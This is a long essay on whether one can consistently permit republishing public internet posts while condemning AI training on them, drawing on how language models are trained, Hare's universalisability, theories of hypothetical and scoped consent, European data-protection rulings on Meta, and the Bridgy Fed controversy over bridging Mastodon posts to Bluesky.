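# Republishing People's Posts and Training AI on Them: Can One Moral Stance Allow the First and Forbid the Second?

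## The two uses and the argument for treating them differently

People quote public internet posts, copy whole forums onto mirror sites and save pages in archives, usually without asking the people who wrote them. AI companies collect the same posts in bulk to train models, also usually without asking. Some people accept the copying and condemn the training. SourceHut, a hosting service for software projects, lets anyone collect its public data in bulk for archives but forbids collecting it to train machine learning models.

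Republishing means showing a post's own words to readers somewhere its author did not put them. It includes quoting, reposting, mirroring, archiving and bridging, in which software automatically passes posts from one network to another. Training means adjusting an AI model's numerical parameters so that it better predicts a body of text or other data. The asymmetric stance is the view that republishing public posts without asking the author is permissible, but training on them without asking is wrong. Its defenders usually appeal to what authors want. They argue that people post to be heard, so republishing gives them something they would probably welcome and training does not. Whether someone can consistently hold both views, on this basis or any other, is a moral question that copyright law does not settle.

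### One post, two uses

Suppose a hobbyist writes a post on a public forum about repairing her garden pump, which had started to leak at the shaft. She explains how to tell a worn seal from a cracked housing, what size of seal to buy, and in what order to put the parts back. The post is about 400 words long, appears under her username, and can be read without a login. A mirror site that keeps a spare copy of the forum copies the post without asking her. An AI company also collects it without asking her and uses it to train a language model, a program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another.

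The post looks much the same on the mirror as it did on the forum, with the same words and usually her username at the top. The mirror also reaches people who might never have visited the forum. Someone with a leaking pump finds the page, reads what she wrote and knows who wrote it. If the forum has closed, the mirror may be the only place left to read the post. A quotation would include only a sentence or two, and careless reposters drop the name, but in every form of republishing a reader reads her sentences.

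The companies behind the best-known chatbots disclose little about how they train their models, but several developers of open models have published their methods, and the main steps are the same for nearly all language models.

The company must first get the page, either by sending out a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, or by starting from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free store of web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent mid-sized model, describes using Common Crawl's pages up to October 2025. Common Crawl's store is itself an archive. This poses a small difficulty for the asymmetric stance, because the act that makes the hobbyist's post available to a trainer may be the kind of archiving the stance permits.

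The company then filters the pages it has crawled. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of that open model started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and removed pages with heavy repetition or common spam phrases, along with any that a classifier did not recognise as English. They also removed duplicates, keeping the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical pages. So if a crawler reached the mirror after it reached the forum, a developer with this rule would discard the hobbyist's own page and train on the mirror's copy. The designer Mantia complained about a similar problem in *Training AI* (2024). Anyone who reposts his work, in good faith or not, takes over the decision whether AI crawlers may have it, because a site's owner states that decision in a file on the site. Filtering can also remove parts of a page. The JoyAI developers built a second model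 to strip out individual lines of advertising, navigation menus and boilerplate, and it could easily remove a username printed in the frame of a forum page as well.

From here we can follow a single post with real numbers, because Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published every step of one small training run in *OPEN-1B*. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. The vocabulary in that run has 128,256 tokens, and the pump post would be roughly 500 tokens long. The program shuffles the documents, joins them end to end with a marker between them, and slices the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The average document in the pool is 1,356 tokens long, so a typical window holds about three, and the pump post might sit between a school worksheet and a page of computer code.

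The model now tries to predict the text. At every position in the window it sees only the tokens that came before, and it assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens that could come next. The program compares this with the token the author actually wrote and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

N is the number of positions and p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose the hobbyist wrote "the water was coming from the shaft seal". If the model, given the text up to "shaft", gives "seal" a probability of 5%, the penalty at that position is about 3.0. If it gives 50%, the penalty is about 0.7. By the end of the OPEN-1B run, the average penalty on text the model had not trained on was 2.58, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in thirteen.

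Last comes the update. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. For each of them the program calculates how the loss would change if that number moved slightly, averages the answer over a large batch of text, and moves the number a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

new parameter = old parameter − (step size × average gradient)

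where the gradient is the calculated rate of change. (Donaghy and colleagues used a refinement that also keeps running averages of past gradients.) For most of the run each update drew on about 4.7 million tokens, so the pump post would supply one part in some 9,400 of a single update. The run made 80,957 updates and used no document twice. Over the whole 400 billion tokens the post's share is one part in 800 million. In a run the size of JoyAI's, at 20.7 trillion tokens, it would be about one part in 41 billion. And since the OPEN-1B run stopped before it had used up its pool, roughly one document in nine never went in at all.

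These figures measure shares of text, not influence. Training adjusts a model more where it predicts badly, so an unusual post can have more influence than its length suggests, and a bland one less. A tiny share also doesn't show that the use is harmless. The novelist Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, stresses that a capable model needs nearly all of the browsable internet and that nothing can replace it. Although removing the pump post alone would change almost nothing, removing every post like it would leave the company without much of a product. Ordinary standards for taking things are hard to apply here because, as Sloan also notes, training leaves all that writing exactly as it was and yet produces something powerful and new.

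Suppose a stranger tells the finished chatbot some months later that a garden pump is leaking at the shaft. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The answer will probably mention the seal. Her post may have contributed to that, along with manuals, shop listings and many other people's posts about leaking pumps. The stranger sees no post, username or link, and the model has no record of which sources shaped its answer. Silas S. Brown, on a personal website, compares asking a model about its training data with asking a person for the exact events that taught them to walk. The comparison fits the ordinary case, but *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a law review note, points out that models sometimes reproduce training text directly.

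Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. When one fetches the hobbyist's page and quotes or paraphrases it to the stranger, it comes much closer to republishing than training does, and it can do this even if no company ever trained on her post. One blogger, in *The public web and consent*, is not particularly bothered that companies train on the blog but is furious at search tools that present its contents as their own.

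### The argument from likely wishes

The defence of the asymmetric stance turns up in fragments more often than whole. In the short post *Google Says It'll Scrape Everything You Post Online for AI*, the writer argues that people who publish openly can expect anyone to read them and have no similar expectation about being "modeled and analyzed". Another blogger, in *Dance like the bots aren't watching?* (2024), asks what the point of posting is if machines return one's thoughts as "remixed fragments stripped of any byline". Laid out in full, the likely-wishes argument runs like this:

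1. People post publicly in order to be heard.
2. Republishing serves that wish.
3. Training does not.
4. An unasked use of a post is permissible if it fits the author's likely wishes, and wrong if it does not.
5. So one may republish public posts without asking, and may not train on them without asking.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about people's motives and what each use does for them, so surveys and interviews could show them to be false. Step 4 is a moral principle, which surveys can't test.

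Step 2 does not guarantee that the author's likely wishes, in step 4, favor republishing. Those wishes are what she would probably say if someone asked her about a particular use. Step 2 is the narrower claim that republishing helps with one purpose she had in posting. The two will usually agree, because wanting to be heard is good evidence that she would say yes to being republished. But the hobbyist might want readers and still say no to this mirror, because it surrounds her post with advertisements for pumps she thinks are rubbish, or because she has since dropped the username and would like it forgotten.

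Step 3 has a bigger problem. Training does seem to do nothing to get the hobbyist heard, at least in the ordinary case, where no reader ever sees her words, but it doesn't follow that she would object. Saving a private copy of a public post does nothing for its author either, and few authors mind. The education writer Stephen Downes, quoted in *Referencing an imaginary 'social contract' that is violated by AI*, is happy for people to read his material elsewhere and doesn't mind AI bots crawling his site so long as they don't overwhelm it, though he would like some credit. He could accept steps 1 and 2, and arguably step 3, and still say yes to a trainer. If the hobbyist were asked and didn't mind, that would be a sort of permission too. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a stronger step 3, which says that most authors would refuse if asked about training.

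Step 4 contains two claims, and the defender needs both. The case for republishing relies on the claim that using a post without asking is permissible if the poster would probably approve. The case against training relies on the stronger claim that using a post without asking is wrong if the poster would probably refuse. A mayor who boasted in a public post about a bridge that later fell down would surely refuse to let a newspaper quote the post, but hardly anyone thinks the newspaper should hold back. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument for the mirror without accepting the argument against the AI company.

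### What consistency requires

Defenders of the asymmetric stance must treat like cases alike, so they can judge the two uses differently only if a relevant difference between the acts justifies it. That difference must also justify different verdicts wherever else it appears. The best-known account of this requirement comes from R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher who called it universalisability.

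On Hare's view, judging one act wrong "logically commits the speaker to making a similar judgement" about anything like it in the relevant respects. As Philip LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare requires someone who judges two apparently similar cases differently to produce a principle that separates them, or at least admit that there is one. Otherwise, they must concede that the judgements are not moral ones. Hare's test case is a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. B would like to say that he ought to imprison A, but by the same principle C ought to imprison B, which B is unlikely to accept.

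B may reply that his own debt is different. Hare allows this if B names a property he would count as relevant even when it worked against him. The mere fact that one of the debtors is B doesn't qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* adds that a principle can be universal, in that it refers to no particular individual, and still be very specific. The asymmetric stance can therefore be stated as a universal rule, such as "Mirror sites may copy public posts and AI companies may not train on them." "The sites I like may copy posts and that company may not" isn't universal, because it refers to particular sites and a particular company.

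Suppose the mirror's operator also posts on forums, and he says an AI company wronged him by training on his posts, a use he would have refused. Hare would have him imagine being the hobbyist and objecting to mirroring as he now objects to training. Would mirroring her posts then be wrong? If he says no, he has no basis for his complaint against the company, unless he can find another difference between the cases and accept it even when it counts against him. If he says yes, he is committed to the principle that it is wrong to use people's words in ways they would refuse, and he needs some reason to think the real hobbyist would not mind the mirror.

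This test rules out very little on its own. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, insisted that universalisability is a logical thesis from which nothing substantially moral follows. Somebody who thinks that anyone may do anything with public text, including their own, passes the test, and so does somebody who thinks nobody may reuse a post in any way without asking. Don Locke, one of the critics LeMasters discusses, thought this made the thesis trivial, since it seems to amount only to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different. That is a fair complaint about how much Hare had proved, but the test can still be used on the asymmetric stance, where the task is to find a difference and see whether the stance's defenders will apply it to other cases.

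Alasdair MacIntyre's objection, which LeMasters also reports, goes further. MacIntyre denied that all moral judgements are universalisable, and gave the example of a person who says "I ought to abstain from participation in war" but declines to condemn responsible people who fight. A blogger could similarly refuse to train a model on strangers' posts without judging those who do. Hare's demand might not apply to such a personal scruple. But the asymmetric stance holds that training on people's posts without asking is wrong whoever does it, so MacIntyre's exemption does not cover it.

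Critics of the stance often call it inconsistent, which can mean contradictory, hypocritical or arbitrary. "The mirror may copy the post" and "the company may not train on it" do not contradict each other, because they concern different acts. A contradiction arises when somebody adds a further claim, such as that anything public is free for anyone to use. Mantia avoids this by holding that "public" means free to access, not free to use. Others do make conflicting claims. Under an article on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter cypherpunks2 (2026), in *Well thought out and sensible position overall*, could see no way to combine "copying data is never theft" with the claim that AI companies are stealing because they infringe copyright. The complaint is right about those claims as worded, but they are copyright slogans, and the asymmetric stance needs neither.

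Hypocrisy is a fault in a person who professes a rule but breaks it, or invokes it only when convenient. The Center for Data Innovation's *selective outrage over ai and copyright* (2025) accuses the music industry of something close to this, because the industry has long relied on borrowing without permission but now objects when AI companies do the same. If the accusation is fair, it is a reason to discount the industry's indignation, but it has no bearing on whether the training is wrong, since someone who steals can still be right that stealing is wrong. The charge also applies only if the same person holds both views. When cypherpunks2 complained about people who want to abolish copyright and also accuse AI companies of theft, another commenter asked for an example of such a person and suspected that the two opinions belonged to separate groups.

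The serious charge is that the stance is arbitrary. The two verdicts are compatible and the person may be sincere, but the acts don't differ in any relevant way. One commenter in the LWN thread, arguing about copyright generally, said that for anti-capitalists the difference was power and class, since both copyright and AI serve global conglomerates that impoverish people. That is a real answer, but it has consequences its supporters may not want. By that standard, a mirror run by a conglomerate would be wrong and a student training a small model at home on the pump post would be acceptable, so the standard does not distinguish republishing from training.

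On the likely-wishes argument, whether an unasked use is right or wrong depends on whether the author would probably have agreed to it. Applied consistently, this gives different verdicts for different authors. If a hobbyist would be delighted to see chatbots give better advice about pumps, the company may train on that hobbyist's posts. If another has fallen out with the forum and would hate to find her post on the mirror, the mirror is wrong to copy it. The asymmetric stance is about public posts in general, so this argument supports it only if most authors would welcome the mirror and refuse the company.

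## How an author's likely wishes could replace consent

In step 4 of the likely-wishes argument, an author's likely wishes determine whether using their posts without asking is right or wrong. It isn't obvious why an answer the author never gave should have any moral force. For example, your seeming generous isn't a good enough excuse for a neighbour to take your ladder without asking.

### Permission given and permission guessed

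Consent ordinarily depends on something a person does. If the hobbyist writes to the mirror's operator and says he may copy her posts, she has given actual consent, and copying that may have been wrong before becomes permissible. She can also give actual consent without words, which philosophers call tacit consent. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) gives the example of a man who climbs into a boxing ring and so arguably permits his opponent to punch him. The closest online equivalent would be a forum member who knows that a mirror copies the forum every night and that one click would keep her posts out, but leaves the setting alone. Her silence can count as consent only because she knew about the mirror and could easily have refused. The silence of someone who has never heard of the mirror doesn't count as consent.

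Hypothetical consent is consent that a person would give but hasn't given, so it involves no act. In Enoch's main example, an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for that. She can't give it, but she would if she were awake, and this seems to make the transfusion permissible. The likely-wishes argument relies on hypothetical consent, because nobody asked the author.

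People who assemble training data have long had trouble separating authors' consent from their likely wishes. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 22 text datasets for training language models, ranging from medical papers to comments on Hacker News, a site where programmers discuss links. It grades the sources in three tiers. The loosest covers anything freely available online, and the middle one covers data collected in compliance with the host site's terms of service. The strictest, authorial consent, covers data whose authors agreed to its use, but it also covers people who never agreed, if they could not reasonably have assumed that nobody would use their data for purposes such as research. The grades also did not determine what was included. The collection contains the e-mails of employees at Enron, the bankrupt energy company, who had no say in the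 matter.

### When a hypothetical yes counts

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to hypothetical consent in the 1970s, when he criticised John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He gave the example of a painting that he would have sold you for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle you to buy it for $100 on Wednesday.

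Dworkin's painting example closely fits old forum posts. If a computer scientist had asked someone in 2012 whether he could use her posts to study language, she would quite likely have said yes without much thought. She now knows what that kind of study can produce. A company that relied on the answer she would have given in 2012 would be like Dworkin's buyer, who claims the painting at the price its owner would have accepted before learning its value.

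Enoch states the same objection in terms of powers. Consent changes what other people may do because it is the exercise of a power, and a power that nobody exercises has no effect, just as water that would have been there under other circumstances does not help a thirsty person. He also worries that hypothetical consent may add nothing even where it seems to matter. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, but her wanting to live is already a reason to give her blood. Likewise, if the hobbyist would agree to the mirror because it helps people with leaking pumps, then helping those people is the reason to run the mirror, and we don't need to ask whether she would agree.

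Against this, Enoch compares two unconscious patients, one who would accept a blood transfusion and one, a Christian Scientist, who would refuse it on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. Enoch isn't certain that the transfusion is permissible in one case and impermissible in the other, but he is quite sure that the cases differ morally. The difference is what each patient would have said. He also replies to the charge of idleness. The willing patient might accept blood because she fears death, obeys doctors, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which, because it's enough that she would accept.

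Enoch then adds a third patient, who would refuse only because he is afraid of needles. This man and the Christian Scientist would give the same answer, yet overriding him seems much less serious. Enoch thinks this is because the man would gladly be rid of his fear, while the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is, so treating her against it is an assault on her self. A hypothetical answer therefore has more weight the more deeply it is rooted in the person's commitments.

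Enoch then separates two reasons why we care about consent. One is non-alienation, the concern that people should be able to live by their deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, the concern that some decisions are simply a person's own to make. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but it's his dinner, so if he insists, the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because we can respect a person's commitments even while she is unconscious. It does nothing for sovereignty, because she hasn't made the decision herself.

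This puts defenders of the asymmetric stance in a difficult position. If what happens to the hobbyist's posts is hers to decide, as the salt is Enoch's, then a guess about her wishes isn't enough, and the mirror's operator has to ask her just as the AI company does. If non-alienation is what matters, a guess can count, but a probable objection to training weighs heavily only if it runs deep. A novelist may regard machine-written prose as an insult to her life's work, while other authors may feel something closer to irritation. Some people also object just as deeply to republishing, such as a man who has left a strict religious community and would be mortified to find his old sermons on a mirror. Enoch's defence therefore protects people with deep objections to either use, whereas the stance allows republishing and forbids training.

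Likely wishes can also play a more modest role, which better suits the republishing half of the argument. Tom Dougherty, a philosopher who works on consent, pointed out to Enoch that we may gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop, since they would probably agree, and we need not ask about their deep commitments first. Enoch allows that in such low-stakes cases hypothetical consent may be no more than evidence about what is permissible. Copying a post about pump seals to a spare site looks much like waking the passenger. But this reasoning only helps show that an act is permitted. If the passenger would rather have slept on to the depot, you have annoyed him, but hardly anyone would say that you wronged him. Defenders who want an author's probable refusal to make training wrong need a case with higher stakes.

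The medical example also differs from the forum case because the patient can't answer, while a forum member often can. The mirror's operator could post a notice on the forum or write to its most active members. If he skips this because it's tedious, he is not in the doctor's position. An AI company can't write to everyone whose pages it trains on, because there are billions of pages, but it chose a method that needs that many.

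Being asked also matters in itself to some people. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Plenty of bloggers are like this colleague. If an author's likely wishes are whatever he would say if asked, then the colleague's likely wishes permit you to take the book, even though taking it without asking goes against what he wants. To get the right answer, we have to consider whether he would mind our going ahead *without asking*.

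### How far a permission from 2012 reaches

A defender might try to avoid hypothetical consent by appealing to actual permission. Someone who posts publicly plainly permits strangers to read her post, and perhaps that permission also covers republishing but not training. The acts that a permission covers make up its scope. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry, illustrates the limits of scope with a woman who lets a man into her home. She has not thereby let anyone else in or allowed him to kiss her.

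Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* is about what determines the limits of consent. According to Elise Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, he considers the view that a permission covers exactly what the giver meant to permit. His chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* gives the argument for this view, which is that controlling whether you consent has little value if you don't also control what you consent to. Dougherty nonetheless rejects the view. In Woodard's example, you lend a friend your summer house and say "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. You have still permitted the Labrador, even if you privately meant to keep Labradors out, because your public words outweigh your private intention.

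On Dougherty's account, a permission covers an act when the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the giver as permitting it. This has to be evidence that both sides must reasonably accept as relevant, such as conventions, earlier dealings and knowledge of the person. It includes evidence the receiver should have looked for, which may just mean asking the giver. How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake if the receiver is mistaken.

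In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen reply to Dougherty that consent is a mental attitude and can change what others may do even if nobody communicates it.

Suppose the hobbyist wrote her pump post in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. If her intention sets the scope of her permission, we need to know how broad that intention was. If she thought people could do whatever they liked with the post, she permitted training without ever imagining it. If she thought only of people reading the post and linking to it, her permission covers neither training nor a bridge to a social network that nobody had built yet. Most likely she thought only that the post might help somebody with a leaking pump, which leaves both uses unsettled, and nobody else can see what she had in mind.

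If the evidence determines the scope of an author's permission, the 2012 post gives some support to allowing republication while forbidding AI training. By then people had been quoting and linking to forum posts for years, and the Internet Archive had been saving web pages since 1996, as a forum member could reasonably be expected to know. Quotation and archiving therefore seem well within what she permitted by posting, though the case for a full copy on a commercial site is weaker. There was no comparable evidence in 2012 that a forum post was open to use in training chatbots. An AI company could point to search engines, which already copied pages in bulk and which most authors welcomed, but search engines copied pages in order to send readers to them.

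This is probably the best argument consent theory offers for the stance, and it doesn't use step 4, because the permission is actual. But it covers old posts better than new ones, because somebody who posts today on a site that openly trains on its users' posts has given different evidence. It also gives authors less control than they might like. The blog post *The public web and consent* holds that publishing on the open web lets others use a writer's work in ways the writer may not like, including AI training. If enough people came to see public posting that way, the evidence would favor the trainers.

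Woodard's main complaint about Dougherty's principle is practical. The receiver must weigh conventions, history, personality and the burden of asking, and the two sides in a dispute will often disagree about which evidence is reasonable. This seems right for forum posts. The hobbyist and the company would probably disagree about whether search engines are a fair comparison, and the principle offers no obvious way to settle it.

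### What "the author's intent" can mean

People on all sides of this dispute talk about what authors intended, and they mean at least three things by it.

An author's likely wishes may mean her purpose in posting. Suppose a hobbyist posted repair advice to help people whose pumps leak. A chatbot trained on her post that tells a stranger to check the shaft seal serves that purpose, arguably better than a mirror site that nobody visits. Her purpose alone therefore doesn't justify allowing republication but forbidding training, unless she also wanted credit or conversation.

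An author's likely wishes may mean the uses she foresaw. In 2012 she could foresee an archive but not a chatbot, so this reading favors allowing republication and forbidding training. But foreseeing a use doesn't mean accepting it. Anyone who has posted online for a while can foresee that spammers will copy their posts and that someone will be rude about them.

Or they may mean the uses she would approve if she understood them and had time to think. Step 4 needs this sense, because it is the only one in which intent amounts to accepting or refusing a particular use. It is also the easiest to abuse. Enoch notes that asking what a person would accept if he were rational may already be asking about the reasons for consent, which leaves out his own answer. An AI company could say that any reasonable author would approve of cheap, good advice for everyone. A critic could say that any informed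 author would refuse to work unpaid for a large corporation. Each would be substituting their own values for the author's. It is safer to imagine that the author knows the facts about the use and keeps her own values, even if they seem silly.

### Guessing for a thousand authors

Whoever uses a batch of posts usually can't tell which of the authors would mind. Here is an invented example. A forum has 1,000 authors. If someone asked them about a certain use, 700 would welcome it and 300 would object. Let *B* be the good done by using the post of an author who welcomes it, and *W* the wrong done by using the post of an author who objects. Then

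value of using all 1,000 posts = 700 × B − 300 × W

If 700 of 1,000 authors would welcome the use, using everyone's posts does more good than harm as long as *W*, the harm of a wrong guess, is less than about 2.3 times *B*, the benefit of a right one. For any group of authors, the use makes sense when the share who would welcome it is greater than *W* / (*W* + *B*). If a wrong guess is three times as bad as a right one is good, more than 75% have to approve, so 700 out of 1,000 is not enough. If it is ten times as bad, about 91% have to approve. So knowing that most authors would agree does not justify using everyone's posts unless we also know how bad a wrong guess is compared with how good a right one is.

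There is a good reason to make *W* larger than *B*. An author whose post nobody copies has usually lost a small benefit that nobody owed her, whereas an author who objects and finds her post copied has a complaint against someone. But if a forum is about to close, the 700 may lose their writing for good unless someone copies it, so *B* could be very large for an archive. Some people will reject the whole calculation because they don't think pleasing 700 people can make up for wronging 300. That view is respectable but demanding, because somebody would nearly always object, so it would also forbid most quotation without permission.

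The obvious solution is to ask authors, which in practice means choosing a default. Under opt-out, the user takes every post except those whose authors refuse, and under opt-in, only those whose authors agree. Suppose only one in five authors ever hears about the choice and acts on it, both among those who would agree and among those who would refuse.

| Policy | Used, author is glad | Used, author objects | Unused, author would have been glad |
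|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything, no way out | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Opt-out | 700 | 240 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 140 | 0 | 560 |
| Use nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Opt-out exposes 240 people to a use they object to, and opt-in denies 560 people a use they would have liked. Opt-out is the better policy if 560 × B is more than 240 × W, which again means W must be less than about 2.3 times B. The ratio is the same because the default only matters for the 800 people who never respond, and they divide 70 to 30 like everyone else. If notices reached everybody, the two policies would give identical results.

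People who object are usually more likely to act than people who don't mind. If half the objectors and only a tenth of the others respond, opt-out includes 150 objectors, while opt-in leaves out 630 willing authors. Opt-in would then be better only if including an objector were more than 4.2 times as bad as including a willing author is good.

That calculation depends on the opt-out working. *The public web and consent* calls it immoral for a company to train first and offer a way out afterwards. A site owner can't block a crawler whose name becomes public only after it has finished crawling, and nothing forces crawlers to obey the file in which the owner refuses them. The web designer Zeldman, in *Your opt-innie wants to talk to your opt-outtie*, agrees that opt-in feels better, but thinks it "meaningless" when a site has no control over the companies that scrape it. An opt-out notice may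 at least deter companies with cautious lawyers. The law review note *Training AI on User-Generated Content* proposes that American states use consumer protection law to require opt-in for users' posts. This is compatible with Zeldman's view, which concerns what site owners can do by themselves.

How long a mistake lasts matters too. The mirror's operator can delete the hobbyist's page the afternoon she complains. According to the law review note, a European user's deletion request doesn't change a model already trained on that user's posts. This makes *W* larger for training, although each post's very small share of a training run makes it smaller.

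*B* and *W* can therefore differ between the two uses, so the asymmetric stance could be right even if authors felt the same way about both. Suppose that for each use 700 authors are willing and 300 are not, and that a wrong guess does an unwilling author 2 units of harm. If being on a mirror is worth 1 to a willing author, mirroring comes out at +100. If being in a training set is worth only half as much, training comes out at −250. The difference in verdict then comes from how much each use benefits or harms authors, not from their likely wishes.

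### Reasonable expectations in European law

European data-protection law contains something close to this weighing. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. One of the main factors in the last step is whether those people could reasonably have expected the use when they handed over the data. In the terms used above, this is a test of foreseen uses, and people can fully expect a use that they hate.

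The leading case on training is a ruling of 23 May 2025 by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court to stop the training, and the court refused. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that alternatives such as synthetic data would not have worked as well. The judges also gave weight to Meta's removal of names and phone numbers and to the posts already being visible to anyone.

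The court held that users had to expect training for anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. It found no such expectation for older posts, because large parts of the public had long known nothing about AI or its need for training data. It also refused to base what users should expect on the tech industry's habit of scraping the web. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who gave his opinion at the hearing, would have set the date almost a year later.

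Training on a Facebook post from 2012 is clearly on the unexpected side of that line, but the court still allowed Meta to do it. Users could object or make their posts private, and the judges thought about six weeks was enough time to do so. They admitted that people who appear in somebody else's posts have no effective way to object, but considered the intrusion fairly slight. The court therefore gave more weight to the working opt-out than to the missing expectation. In the terms of the invented example, it set a low *W* and a high *B*, though most of that *B* was Meta's interest and Europe's ambition to lead in AI, and very little of it went to the authors.

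The date also raises a moral difficulty, because Meta created the expectation itself by announcing its plan. If expectations alone could justify a use, a company could permit itself to do almost anything by issuing a press release first. A notice counts for more when users can still act on it, because staying then begins to look like tacit consent. It also has to reach them, and Taylor Wessing warns that a general line in a privacy policy may not be enough, since people rarely notice it. A notice can't work backwards either. According to conference slides from DSRI (2025), a German foundation for law and computing, privacy notices can create expectations only from the moment people receive them under an opinion of the European data protection authorities.

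The Cologne ruling was controversial from the start. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise's *Cologne ruling*, a German news report. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after a summary review. That decision is final, but heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still contest the matter in a full case. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed a similar application from a Dutch foundation for lack of urgency, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

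In December 2026 Meta lost a case in which its users' expectations counted against it. The General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), a press release on the judgment, reports that users could not reasonably have expected Meta to use their data for behavioural advertising without their consent. Meta had also failed to show that less intrusive means would not have been enough. The advertising was based on people's behaviour, including their location and the ads they interacted with. They had never published this information, so the judgment is of little help in assessing the use of a post that its author made public.

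## Do authors want their posts republished?

According to step 2 of the likely-wishes argument, republishing serves an author's wish to be heard. A court can ask whether people should have expected a particular use of their posts, but this step depends on whether authors are glad to be republished. They very probably are for some kinds of republishing.

Quotation with a link is the easiest case. If a member of a plumbing forum quotes two sentences of the pump post and links to the rest, the hobbyist gains readers who can see that she wrote it, follow the link and ask her questions under the post. If she has since corrected the size of the seal, they will find the correction too.

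Reposting inside a platform is nearly as safe. The repost button shows the original post, under its author's name, to the reposter's followers, and authors usually get a notice. If they delete the post, the reposts normally disappear too. People who post publicly can see the button under every post, including their own, so their silence comes close to the tacit consent of the man who climbs into the boxing ring.

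The case for rescuing a forum that is about to close is different, because the copy may be all that is left of the pump post. The rescuers also can't easily ask permission, since many members will have changed their e-mail addresses. When Yahoo closed GeoCities, its free host for personal home pages, in 2009, volunteers copied as much as they could before the deadline. I doubt many people would mind having their repair advice saved this way. I am less sure about a forum where teenagers complained about their parents in 2004, because some of them are now nearing forty and may have been glad when it closed.

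### The plan to copy Mastodon posts to Bluesky

Authors seldom get to say what they think of a copy before anyone makes it. In February 2024 some of them did.

The fediverse is a network of independently run servers that pass posts to one another, and Mastodon is the best-known software for running one. Bluesky is a separate network, built by a company on a different technical standard, so users of one can't ordinarily follow users of the other. Ryan Barrett, a software engineer, was building Bridgy Fed to connect the two. When somebody on Bluesky first asked to follow a Mastodon user, Bridgy Fed would set up a copy of that user's account on Bluesky and pass on their public posts. Mastodon users who didn't want this had to opt out. *Bridge to Bluesky*, a user's warning, explained that they could do so by putting the tag #nobridge in their profile or writing to Barrett.

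Barrett (2024), in *Moderate people, not code*, had given his reasons three weeks earlier. Mastodon's own search feature covers only the posts of people who switch it on. Four months after its launch, a count of about 800,000 users found that 4% had done so. Barrett thought most of the others had never heard of the setting or hadn't bothered with it, and that a bridge to 4% of people would be "drastically less useful". The loss is worse than the percentage suggests, because a conversation needs both sides. If one user in 25 on each network had joined, and they were scattered at random, only one pair in 625 could have talked in both directions. (Friends would join together, so the real figure would be higher.)

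A commenter on the essay replied that the 4% was a good thing. In their experience, most people don't want strangers to find them and would rather meet friends of friends. The commenter, who had sung in a chorus for as many as 20,000 people, did want an audience and had opted in.

Many of the objections to Barrett's announcement were furious, and some were abusive. Calmer ones appear in *The Bluesky Bridge*, a discussion among members of social.coop, a Mastodon server that its users run as a co-operative. One member wrote that they had no account on corporate services precisely to keep those companies from using their words. Another was happy for other people to talk to Bluesky but objected to having to keep track of every new company and bridge to refuse them all. This member argued that it is easier for people who want a connection to ask, because they already know which friends they want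 to reach.

The moderator who opened the discussion also complained that Bluesky could sell the posts for analysis or train AI models on them. So at least some of the opposition to this republishing was about AI training.

Other objections concerned safety. The writer Erin Kissane, on wrecka.ge, points out that many early fediverse communities were made up of outsiders, including LGBTQ people and sex workers, who got some protection from a network that was small and hard to search. She also describes a problem for anyone with a bridged account. If she posts on Bluesky that she loves pancakes and strangers accuse her of hating waffles, she can hide their replies there. She can't hide them on the bridged copy of her account, which represents her but isn't under her control.

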